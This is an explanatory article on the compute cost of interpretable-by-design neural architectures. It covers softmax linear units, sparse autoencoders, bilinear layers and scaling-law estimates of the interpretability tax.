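# The capability cost of interpretable-by-design neural architectures at frontier scale

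## What an interpretability tax is and how to measure it

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. Their developers choose an architecture and training data, and a training algorithm then sets billions of internal numbers, called weights. People cannot read these weights the way a programmer reads code. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the weights do. Most of them study models after training, which is called post-hoc interpretability. A smaller number change the architecture or the training so that some of the model's internal parts are readable. These models are called interpretable by design.

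The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable by design. Constraining a network's internals rules out some of the solutions that training could otherwise have found. The standing worry for language models is that an interpretable model may therefore predict text worse than an ordinary one, or need more computing to do as well. The interpretability tax is that shortfall, measured against the best ordinary model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) says that belief in such a tax has led developers to train the most capable model they can and try to reverse-engineer it later. Whether the belief is right depends on the design and, to an awkward degree, on how the tax is measured.

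### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads the residual stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the resulting vector into a probability for each token that could come next.

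Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: it computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and copies over a weighted mix of their contents. The MLP layer then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector $h$ by a matrix to get a much wider vector, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to width $d$:

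$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The entries of the wide middle vector are the neurons. Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, a single neuron is a natural place to look for meaning. The residual stream has no such preferred axes, because one could rotate the whole space without changing the computation, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

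Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens in a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats. At a loss of 2.8 nats, the model gives the right token a typical probability of about 6 percent, and at 1.9 nats, about 15 percent.

### Why dense models are hard to read

In a dense model, nearly all weights are nonzero and every token passes through all of them. Such a model would be easier to interpret if each neuron stood for one concept. Some neurons do, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that they seem to be rare in large language models. More often a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming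 tokens and proper names, depending on context.

The leading explanation is superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can have many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions if the features overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, which is tolerable as long as only a few features are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed this in a tiny network with five features and two dimensions. When all the features are often active, the network represents only the two most important. As they become rarer, it represents more of them, until all five share the two dimensions. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea by suggesting that a dense model may approximate a much larger, untangled,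 sparse network.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. But if the hypothesis is roughly right, we should expect a tax, because superposition lets a dense model store more features in a limited width. A design that forbids it has to store fewer features or become wider.

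### Explaining a model afterwards

The best-known post-hoc tool for superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers take a trained model, record its internal vectors $h$ at some layer, and train a second, small network on them. Its encoder turns $h$ into a code $z$ with several times as many entries as $h$, and its decoder multiplies $z$ by a matrix $D$ to rebuild the original. The training objective is

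$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each column of $D$ is then a candidate feature, and people (or another model) name it by looking at the passages that activate it. The method reaches large models. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, cite reports of up to 34 million features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

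An SAE doesn't change the original model, so it puts no tax on that model's capability. However, its explanations may not be faithful, meaning they may not describe what the model computes. Barez and colleagues report that retraining the same SAE from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features. A general feature can also miss cases that a more specific one covers. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not fire on "short" because a separate feature for "short" fires instead. The most worrying result, cited by Mack and colleagues, is that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, get automated interpretability scores close to those of SAEs trained on real models. A high score may therefore reflect patterns in the text or the SAE rather than the model's computation.

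A model that is interpretable by design avoids part of this problem because it computes with its readable parts. But people may still not understand the whole model. Barez and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, and every design in this field leaves some part of the model uninterpreted.

### Four ways to state the cost

The simplest way to measure an interpretability tax is to train an interpretable model and an ordinary one on the same text and report the difference in their loss, in nats. This gap is easy to measure but hard to convert into compute, because closing a gap of 0.1 nats can take little extra compute for a small model and a great deal for a large one.

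Tokens to equal loss is a more informative measure: how much more text the interpretable model needs to match the baseline's loss. It leaves out training speed, so a third measure is wall-clock time per token. Counting arithmetic operations can't replace timing, because graphics processors are fast at large dense matrix multiplications and slow at scattered memory access, so a design with few operations may still run slowly. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), a benchmark of training algorithms on models of 17 to 137 million parameters, found that the overhead of one family of methods showed up in wall-clock time but not in the operation count.

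A fourth way to measure the tax is by the added cost of running the finished model. Extra training text adds a one-time cost, while a larger model or slower layers also add to the cost of every use. For a model with a mass audience, that recurring cost could matter more than the cost of training. Gao and colleagues report a penalty of 100 to 1,000 times for both training and inference.

The best common unit among these is the compute multiplier, which is how many times more training compute the interpretable design needs to reach the same loss. It expresses the tax in a resource that labs buy, and it combines two of the other figures, the extra training tokens and the extra time per token. Mack and colleagues, who use the term "interpretability tax", found that one of their 1.3-billion-parameter models needed 6.7 times the tokens and 1.22 times the time per token, which multiply to about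 8 times the training time on the same hardware. The multiplier excludes the compute needed to run the trained model, which has to be reported separately.

### What an unfair baseline does

A multiplier is a ratio, so a badly trained ordinary model distorts it just as a badly trained readable one does. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from research on optimizers, the algorithms that update the weights. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) advises readers to treat every claimed speedup as the baseline's resources to reach a target divided by the new method's, and then to ask which resource, which target and how well tuned a baseline. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) did this for eleven optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, using models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Most of the optimizers had claimed or hoped-for gains over the standard one, AdamW.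 Tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times shrank to at most 1.4, and to about 1.1 at the largest model size.

*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) similarly found that about 90 percent of a newer technique's reported gain disappeared at small scale once the baseline was tuned as carefully. The remaining gain grew with model size, so the result of a fair comparison at one size may not hold at another.

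A poorly tuned baseline makes the measured interpretability tax too low. If a readable model needs 6 times the compute of a baseline, but proper tuning would have halved the baseline's compute, the true tax is 12. The measured tax is also likely to be too high in some cases, because engineers have spent years tuning ordinary transformers and perhaps a few months on any given alternative. Nobody can rule out that a better recipe has yet to be found.

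The measured tax also depends on which ordinary model is the baseline. Many strong models are now mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate from the literature that this saves about a factor of 2 over a dense transformer. A tax of 3 against a dense baseline could then be 6 against the best available model, unless the readable design can also use a mixture of experts.

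### How a tax changes with scale

Almost every test of a readable design uses models far smaller than the frontier, so the useful question is what happens to the multiplier on the way up. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how loss falls with size, data and compute, give a way to think about it. In the best-known one, the Chinchilla law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens has the loss

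$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so each compute budget has a best split between model size $N$ and amount of training text $D$. If developers always choose that split, the loss depends only on compute $C$ and equals $E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$. The floor $E$ is the loss that remains because no model can predict text perfectly. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows.

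Now let the standard design follow $E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$ and the readable one $E + B\,C^{-\beta}$. The readable design needs some larger budget $C'$ to match the standard design at $C$. Setting the two losses equal, the floors cancel:

$$A\,C^{-\alpha} = B\,C'^{-\beta}$$

Solving for $C'$ and dividing by $C$ gives the compute multiplier:

$$M(C) = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

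If the exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the tax is a fixed factor at every scale. That factor can be large even when the coefficients are close. With an exponent of 0.060, a coefficient $B$ only 5 percent above $A$ gives a multiplier of 2.3. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the tax grows with compute. If $\beta$ is larger, the tax shrinks and eventually becomes a saving.

As a hypothetical example with invented numbers for the readable design, let $\alpha = 0.060$ and $\beta = 0.055$, and suppose there is no tax at $10^{20}$ operations, so a researcher testing at that scale would find none. The exponent $\alpha/\beta - 1$ is 1/11, about 0.091. At $10^{26}$ operations, roughly the scale of a frontier training run, compute has grown a million-fold and the multiplier is $10^{6/11}$, about 3.5.

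A higher floor is worse, because if the readable design levels off above $E$, it can never reach some losses that the standard design can. The multiplier climbs as the standard model's loss nears the readable design's floor, and below that floor no amount of compute lets the readable design match it. The table compares the three cases. Its last row assumes a floor 0.1 nats higher and otherwise uses the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small transformers, $1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$.

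| Hypothetical readable design | $10^{20}$ | $10^{22}$ | $10^{24}$ | $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same exponent (0.060), coefficient 5% higher | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Exponent 0.055 against 0.060, no tax at $10^{20}$ | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Floor 0.1 nats higher | 2.6 | 4.4 | 11 | 49 |

If a readable model trails the standard model by a constant 0.1 nats at every budget, then once the standard model is trained with about $4 \times 10^{31}$ operations, the readable model cannot match its loss with any amount of compute. A steady gap in loss should therefore not reassure anyone.

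Scaling curves sometimes diverge. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before them, at 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The fitted exponents for how loss falls with compute were 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 nats above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. Undoing several later refinements of the transformer barely changed its exponent. So some architectural differences increase the compute needed by a constant factor and others by a factor that grows with scale, and a test at a single size can't show which kind a difference is.

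Small experiments also estimate these quantities imprecisely. Madsen and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.060 for their ordinary next-token model (in a fit without a floor), with a 90 percent interval of plus or minus 0.002. An error of that size in the hypothetical $\beta$ could move the multiplier at $10^{26}$ from 3.5 to as low as 2.1 or as high as 6.2. Floors are even harder to estimate. A separate fit to the same model put its floor at 1.86 nats, with an interval from 1.52 to 1.93. That 0.4-nat range is four times the difference that produced a 49-fold tax in the table. Extrapolating a tax from small models to the frontier is therefore informed guesswork, and any estimate needs a wide range.

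The interpretability gained has no such common unit. Gao and colleagues count the connections in the smallest part of a model that can still do a given task. Madsen and colleagues measure what share of a prediction passes through concepts instead of an unexplained remainder. Barez and colleagues ask whether removing a feature removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether it affects anything else. A design may do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Evaluating a design therefore means establishing how much capability it loses, how that loss changes with scale, and what it makes readable.

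## Softmax linear units, Anthropic's attempt of 2022 to make neurons readable

In June 2022 Anthropic published the first well-known attempt by a frontier lab to make a language model more interpretable by changing its architecture. Its researchers already understood how some small attention-only transformers worked, but they had made very little progress on MLP layers, even the first one in a model. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the people trying to reverse-engineer these networks can also design them. The team changed a single function in the MLP layer, hoping that more neurons would each represent one thing.

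### How the function works

Anthropic changed $\sigma$, the activation function of the layer's neurons. Many transformers of the time used GELU, which is close to $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that works as a gate, letting large positive inputs through and blocking large negative ones. Each neuron's gate depends only on that neuron's own input.

The softmax linear unit (SoLU) makes the gates depend on each other. For neuron $i$ it computes

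$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fractions are positive and sum to 1 across the layer, so one can be close to 1 only if the rest are close to 0. In a layer of four neurons with inputs (4, 2, 2, 2), GELU would leave the inputs almost unchanged, while SoLU turns them into about (2.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The first neuron goes from twice as active as each of the others to about 15 times as active.

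This matters for superposition because a model in superposition stores a feature as a pattern over several neurons. Suppose a layer has eight neurons, and compare a feature that sits in one of them with a feature spread over four. Both input vectors below have length 4 (the square root of the sum of squares):

$$\text{SoLU}(4,0,0,0,0,0,0,0) \approx (3.5,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0)$$

$$\text{SoLU}(2,2,2,2,0,0,0,0) \approx (0.44,\,0.44,\,0.44,\,0.44,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0)$$

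The first vector keeps 89 percent of its length and the second keeps 22 percent, so a model with this function should do better if its important features have their own neurons.

Competition between neurons in the softmax can weaken even features that align with a single neuron. If two neurons are strongly and equally active, the softmax multiplies each activation by about half. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

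### The capability cost

Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the larger ones lost more. Matching an ordinary model would therefore take a SoLU model roughly 1.4 to 2 times as large. For a fixed amount of text, training compute would rise by the same factor, and the compute needed to run the finished model would rise by a similar one. A penalty that grows with size is a bad sign for frontier models, even if this one may seem tolerable next to those of some other designs.

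Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalisation (LayerNorm) directly after SoLU. LayerNorm is a standard component that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. They expected it to help with the scale of the activations and make training easier, and adding it removed the penalty.

The comparison covered models from 10 million parameters (one layer) to 50 billion (64 layers), each about four times the size of the last. Every SoLU model with the extra LayerNorm matched an ordinary model of between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. Their losses, which ranged from 1.6 to 3 nats, usually differed by no more than 0.01 nats. At 50 billion parameters, the SoLU model matched an ordinary one 1.01 times its size. Scores on seven sets of test questions showed no systematic difference, although SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of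 factual knowledge. Training with SoLU was less than 1 percent slower.

The interpretability tax in these figures is indistinguishable from zero, and the models are far larger than the 1.3-billion-parameter ones that Mack and colleagues tested. The comparison was reasonably fair to the ordinary models, because both kinds of model used settings that the team had chosen earlier for the ordinary ones, and tuning for SoLU could only have improved its results. But the ordinary models lacked the extra LayerNorm. If that layer would improve them too, the proper baseline is stronger and SoLU's true tax is above zero.

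### How people rated the neurons

To test whether the neurons were easier to read, the team took 60 random neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart at each of five sizes. They took another 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for 660 in all. For each neuron, an evaluator looked at about 20 passages on which it fired strongly, with the active tokens highlighted. The evaluator had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80 percent of the strongest firings. The evaluators were some of the paper's authors, but they didn't know which model a neuron came from.

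"Softmax Linear Units" reports that, in models of 1 to 40 layers, evaluators judged about 35 percent of ordinary neurons and about 60 percent of SoLU neurons interpretable. With LayerNorm but not SoLU, the share was about halfway between the two.

In the 64-layer model the gain was much smaller, from 33 percent to 42. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in a larger model may represent concepts too sophisticated for a person to recognise in two minutes. They also allow that something about very deep models may weaken SoLU's effect.

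The sample is too small to distinguish between these explanations, or even to establish that there was a decline. With 60 neurons from each model, the gap is about five neurons. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −8 to +26 percentage points, so the result is compatible with both no gain and the full 25-point gain of the smaller models. The finding for the smaller models, which extends to about 12 billion parameters, is much firmer because it rests on 240 neurons of each kind.

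A bigger problem is that evaluators rated each neuron using only the passages on which it fired most strongly. A neuron can respond to one thing when it fires strongly, which SoLU specifically encourages, and still respond to many things when it fires weakly. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they now consider this measure a poor guide for experiments that aim to build models with single-meaning neurons.

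Still, the SoLU models helped the researchers find neurons they could interpret. In a one-layer model, a neuron's output feeds directly into the prediction, so researchers can check a guess about its meaning against the tokens it makes more likely. One neuron fired on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. As expected, it raised the probability of random-looking mixed-case tokens and lowered that of common English words.

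In larger models, many early neurons assembled tokens into meaningful units. Three separate neurons responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Some middle neurons were more abstract, including one that fired on numbers only when they were counts of people. Late neurons often broke words back into tokens. For example, one fired on "st" and raised the probability of "rag", as in "stragglers". The team had been unable to find most of this in ordinary models. However, these were selected examples, and the team was not very confident in most of its interpretations.

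### Features hidden by the normalisation

The extra LayerNorm made SoLU competitive, and it also gave the researchers their main reason to doubt the result. LayerNorm ignores the overall size of its input: doubling or halving every entry leaves the output the same. It therefore undoes part of what SoLU does. Applied to the two eight-neuron outputs from before, and leaving out LayerNorm's learned adjustments, it gives

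$$\text{LN}(3.5,\,0,\,\ldots,\,0) \approx (2.6,\,-0.4,\,\ldots,\,-0.4)$$

$$\text{LN}(0.44,\,0.44,\,0.44,\,0.44,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0) = (1,\,1,\,1,\,1,\,-1,\,-1,\,-1,\,-1)$$

After LayerNorm, both vectors have length 2.8. SoLU had cut the spread-out feature to a quarter of the other's length, and LayerNorm restored it completely. The rest of the model receives this restored vector, but the evaluators looked at the vector before LayerNorm.

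The algebra leads to the same place. The softmax denominator is the same for every neuron in the layer, so LayerNorm cancels it:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

A model trained with $x \cdot e^x$ in place of SoLU would give the same outputs. SoLU's denominator, which makes the gates sum to 1, changes only the activations that people inspect.

The exponential still favours large entries. In the (4, 2, 2, 2) example, the three smaller entries stay far below the large one, because LayerNorm restores the vector's overall size but not the original proportions between its entries. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that SoLU models have two tiers of features. First-tier features have their own neurons and dominate when present. Second-tier features are spread over many neurons at low activation and have a large effect only when no first-tier feature is active. The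 paper describes this as "smuggling" superposition through the layer.

The direct evidence for smuggling is slight. One researcher took a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body, and sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fit that description. Far more of the weak activations were unrelated to the description after LayerNorm than before it. However, he did not sort the passages blind, and he examined only one neuron.

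At a hackathon, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues later looked for the effect in a one-layer SoLU model (*Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, 2023). They searched for neurons that had small activations before LayerNorm but a large effect on the prediction after it, and found no distinct group of such neurons. They also found that LayerNorm amplified the positions where smuggling seemed most likely no more than it amplified random ones. They warn that they worked quickly and didn't check the results carefully, and they consider the question open.

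It is also unclear how much of the recovered performance came from hidden features. LayerNorm may also have improved training, which is why the team added it. Elhage and colleagues attribute "at least part" of the improvement to hidden features. They consider this circumstantial evidence for superposition, because performance fell when SoLU suppressed features spread across neurons and recovered when the model could use them again.

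If Elhage and colleagues are right, the share of readable neurons is a misleading measure of how much of the model people understand. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could explain most of the neurons and still miss features that the model needs. Those features might also be harder to find than in an ordinary model, because they sit in activations small enough to overlook. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because they understood many more features than before.

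In later designs too, a constrained model may recover its performance through a route that nobody reads, such as the residual route in concept models, which carries whatever the named concepts leave out. Equal benchmark scores don't rule this out. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a test called stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the late layers of another through a simple linear map. The test exposed differences between SoLU and GELU layers that ordinary benchmarks did not easily reveal. Barez and colleagues conclude that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition intact, and they see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by making most of its weights zero.

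### Why Anthropic turned to sparse autoencoders

SoLU remained in use mainly as a research tool. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), for example, used a six-layer SoLU model to test an automatic method for explaining neurons, because that model's neurons were easier to interpret. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2023) reported that the team was now concentrating instead on extracting features from ordinary, already trained models.

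In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues explained in *Towards Monosemanticity* why they considered the architectural route "fundamentally non-viable". They had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, a much stricter constraint than SoLU's. This rules out superposition, because no feature can be a pattern over several neurons, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

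They explained this with a toy example. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Only one feature is present at a time, and each determines the next token.

- If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. The average loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82 nats.
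- If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats.

The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss, so training favours it. Under a squared-error objective, however, both options in this example have a loss of 0.5. This helps explain the appeal of sparse autoencoders, whose squared-error objective avoids this particular pressure to mix features.

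The argument is weaker than the word "non-viable" suggests. It depends on a shortage of neurons. With four neurons, the toy model could give each feature its own neuron and reach a loss of zero. Real text presumably contains far more useful features than any practical layer has neurons, but that makes it an argument about how large a layer would have to be. It is also an argument against models in which every neuron has a single meaning, a much higher standard than being easier to read.

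Sparse autoencoders also let labs study a model without making it less capable or more expensive to train. Elhage and colleagues had conceded that asking companies to spend millions of dollars more for a model of equal performance would be a "tough sell". Bricken and colleagues demonstrated the method on a one-layer transformer whose MLP layer had only 512 neurons, and broke that layer down into as many as 131,072 features. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, described the next main obstacle as engineering rather than science.

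No lab appears to have said publicly that a production model uses SoLU. Anthropic doesn't publish the full architecture of its Claude models, so outsiders can't rule out that they use it, but the company's verdict on the approach makes this unlikely. Developers of models with published weights have generally chosen a different design called SwiGLU, which multiplies two transformed copies of the layer's input together. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that SwiGLU is more efficient than functions such as GELU and has replaced them. He lists Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral among the model families that use this type of layer.

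## Bilinear and gated layers

SwiGLU, the MLP design that replaced GELU in most open models, is one small change away from a layer that people can analyse exactly. A SwiGLU layer multiplies the residual stream vector $x$ by two matrices, $L$ and $R$. It applies a nonlinear function called swish to the first result, multiplies the two results entry by entry (written $\odot$), and uses a third matrix $D$ to return to the original width:

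$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = D\,(\text{swish}(Lx) \odot Rx), \qquad \text{swish}(z) = z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z)$$

Each neuron takes two readings of the same vector, and one reading controls how much of the other gets through. Engineers call layers of this type gated linear units, or GLUs. Deleting the sigmoid leaves a bilinear layer:

$$\text{Bilinear}(x) = D\,(Lx \odot Rx)$$

A bilinear layer is still nonlinear, since doubling $x$ quadruples the output. But each output is a sum of products of two inputs, with fixed coefficients that can be calculated from the layer's three matrices. A SwiGLU layer has no such fixed coefficients, because its sigmoid varies with the input.

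*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed using bilinear layers to make language models easier to reverse-engineer. In an ordinary MLP layer, which neurons activate depends on the input, so the weights alone don't explain how the layer builds its output features. A bilinear layer builds them from pairs of input features. Sharkey hoped that people could learn the rules for combining input features instead of listing every output feature. That would help a great deal if superposition lets a layer hold far more features than anyone could list.

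### The interaction matrix

Take one direction $u$ in the layer's output, such as the direction that makes the word "good" more likely. Let $l_a$ and $r_a$ be the rows of $L$ and $R$ that belong to neuron $a$, and let $c_a$ be the strength with which that neuron writes along $u$. Adding up the neurons gives

$$u^\top \text{Bilinear}(x) = \sum_a c_a\,(l_a^\top x)(r_a^\top x) = x^\top Q\,x$$

$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a c_a\,(l_a r_a^\top + r_a l_a^\top)$$

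The matrix $Q$ is the interaction matrix for $u$. Its entries give the weight of every pair of inputs. The second formula averages the two orders of each pair, which makes $Q$ symmetric and leaves the output alone, because $x_i x_j = x_j x_i$. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so

$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^\top x)^2$$

The layer compares $x$ with a set of fixed patterns, squares each result and takes a sum with fixed weights. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few patterns account for nearly all of the layer's output in that direction.

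For a small example, let $x_1$ be 1 when the text contains a negation such as "not", and let $x_2$ be 1 when it contains a negative idea such as "bad". Give the layer a single neuron with $l = (1, 0)$, $r = (0, 1)$ and $c = 1$. Its output is $x_1 x_2$, and

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are $+\tfrac12$, with eigenvector $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, and $-\tfrac12$, with eigenvector $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. The output is therefore

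$$\tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1 - x_2)^2$$

With "not" alone, the two terms are $\tfrac14$ and $-\tfrac14$, and they cancel. With both "not" and "bad", the first term is 1 and the second is 0. One positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size therefore indicate a layer that responds only when two things occur together.

### What researchers have read from the weights

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) first tried this on small image classifiers with one bilinear layer. For a model that recognises handwritten digits, they computed each digit's interaction matrix and drew its main eigenvectors as images. Many looked like a whole digit or a characteristic stroke. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two detected the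 bottom part. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit preserved almost all of the model's accuracy. Models trained from different random starts had similar top eigenvectors.

The eigenvectors also showed that models trained without added noise sometimes relied on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used this flaw to design, by hand and without running the model, a mask that made it misread digits. The clean, digit-like patterns mostly came from models trained on noisy images, so they can't be attributed to the architecture alone.

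Pearce and colleagues then took a task from a public interpretability challenge, in which contestants have to work out the hidden rule that an image classifier follows. The classifier was meant to answer "true" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Other researchers had already solved the original challenge. The method doesn't work on the architecture used there, so they trained a bilinear model on the same task. A single large eigenvector showed the target picture. This was a favourable case, because a squared match gives the same result for a pattern and its negative.

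The language result came from a six-layer transformer with about 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One output feature of an MLP layer made words such as "good" and "safe" more likely after a negation. Its interaction matrix resembled the two-input example, in that negation features and negative-sentiment features interacted strongly with each other and hardly at all with themselves. The two outlying eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66, and their eigenvectors alone approximated the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.76 when it was active.

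Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. Finding it also took more than the weights, because the input and output features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the model's activations. The quality of those autoencoders mattered a lot. In a model of 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors predicted the average feature with a correlation of 0.17, which rose to 0.59 when the autoencoder was trained for 16 times as long. The usual measures of autoencoder quality barely changed with the longer training.

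### What happens when layers stack up

These analyses cover one layer at a time. A bilinear layer multiplies pairs of inputs, and a second layer multiplies those products together, giving products of up to four inputs. In general, $L$ layers can produce products of up to $2^L$ inputs (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025, *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*). At the children's-story model's width of 512, one layer has about 130,000 possible terms for each output, two layers have 2.9 billion, and six have about $10^{86}$, not counting the terms that attention adds.

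The number of eigenvectors also grows as the width raised to the power of the depth, because each eigenvector in the last layer has its own set in the layer below. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) concluded that a full decomposition probably won't scale to large models unless the method improves.

Dooms and colleagues trained a three-layer bilinear network on photographs of house numbers and found that the computation in its first two layers was almost entirely linear, which let them trace digit patterns back through all three layers. They could also discard about 70 percent of the network's internal dimensions without losing accuracy. They expect deeper models to be harder to interpret.

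Researchers can also calculate some properties of the whole polynomial without writing it out. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks one layer at a time, using only matrices of ordinary size, and gets an exact score for how similar their functions are. The score needs no test data, but it averages over random inputs that may not resemble real ones.

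To test their similarity score, the researchers planted a backdoor in a one-layer image classifier, so that a small black diamond in the corner of an image made the model answer "9" in 96 percent of cases. The model's answers on clean images hardly changed. The researchers then measured how much more alike two saved versions of the model were when both came from before or both from after the backdoor training than when one came from each. The difference was 0.09 when they compared outputs on clean images, 0.24 when they used their own score, and 0.43 when they applied that score only to the part of the network that produces the answer "9". An auditor using this method would still need an earlier, clean version of the model to compare against. The only language model in the paper had 2.9 million parameters, two attention layers and no MLP layers.

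### The cost of bilinear MLP layers

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) made the first relevant comparison, though it did not study interpretability. It tested several gated layers in a transformer of about 220 million parameters trained to fill in missing stretches of text. Gated layers have three matrices where ordinary ones have two, so Shazeer gave them two-thirds as many neurons to keep parameters and compute equal. The final losses were 1.677 for ReLU (the standard function at the time), 1.648 for the bilinear layer and 1.636 for SwiGLU.

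The bilinear layer beat the old standard but lost narrowly to SwiGLU, which is the proper baseline. Other researchers confirmed SwiGLU's advantage in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), where a model of 223 million parameters reached a loss of 1.806 with SwiGLU and 1.865 without it. Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of gated layers and credited it to "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the theoretical reasons remain poorly understood, so theory offers little help in predicting how the gap between bilinear layers and SwiGLU will change with scale.

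Pearce and colleagues directly compared bilinear and SwiGLU layers in six-layer transformers of about 30 million parameters, trained on the same children's stories. With equal data, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.321 for SwiGLU, which reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6 percent less training. With equal training time, the losses were nearly the same, 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for SwiGLU, because each SwiGLU step took longer.

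The equal-time result probably overstates the case for bilinear layers. A sigmoid takes very little arithmetic, and in simple code much of its running time goes to moving numbers in and out of memory. Engineers can avoid most of that by fusing several operations into one kernel, a program for the graphics processor. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that doing so might change their result. A frontier lab would have fused kernels, so a compute multiplier of about 1.06 is the better estimate from this experiment.

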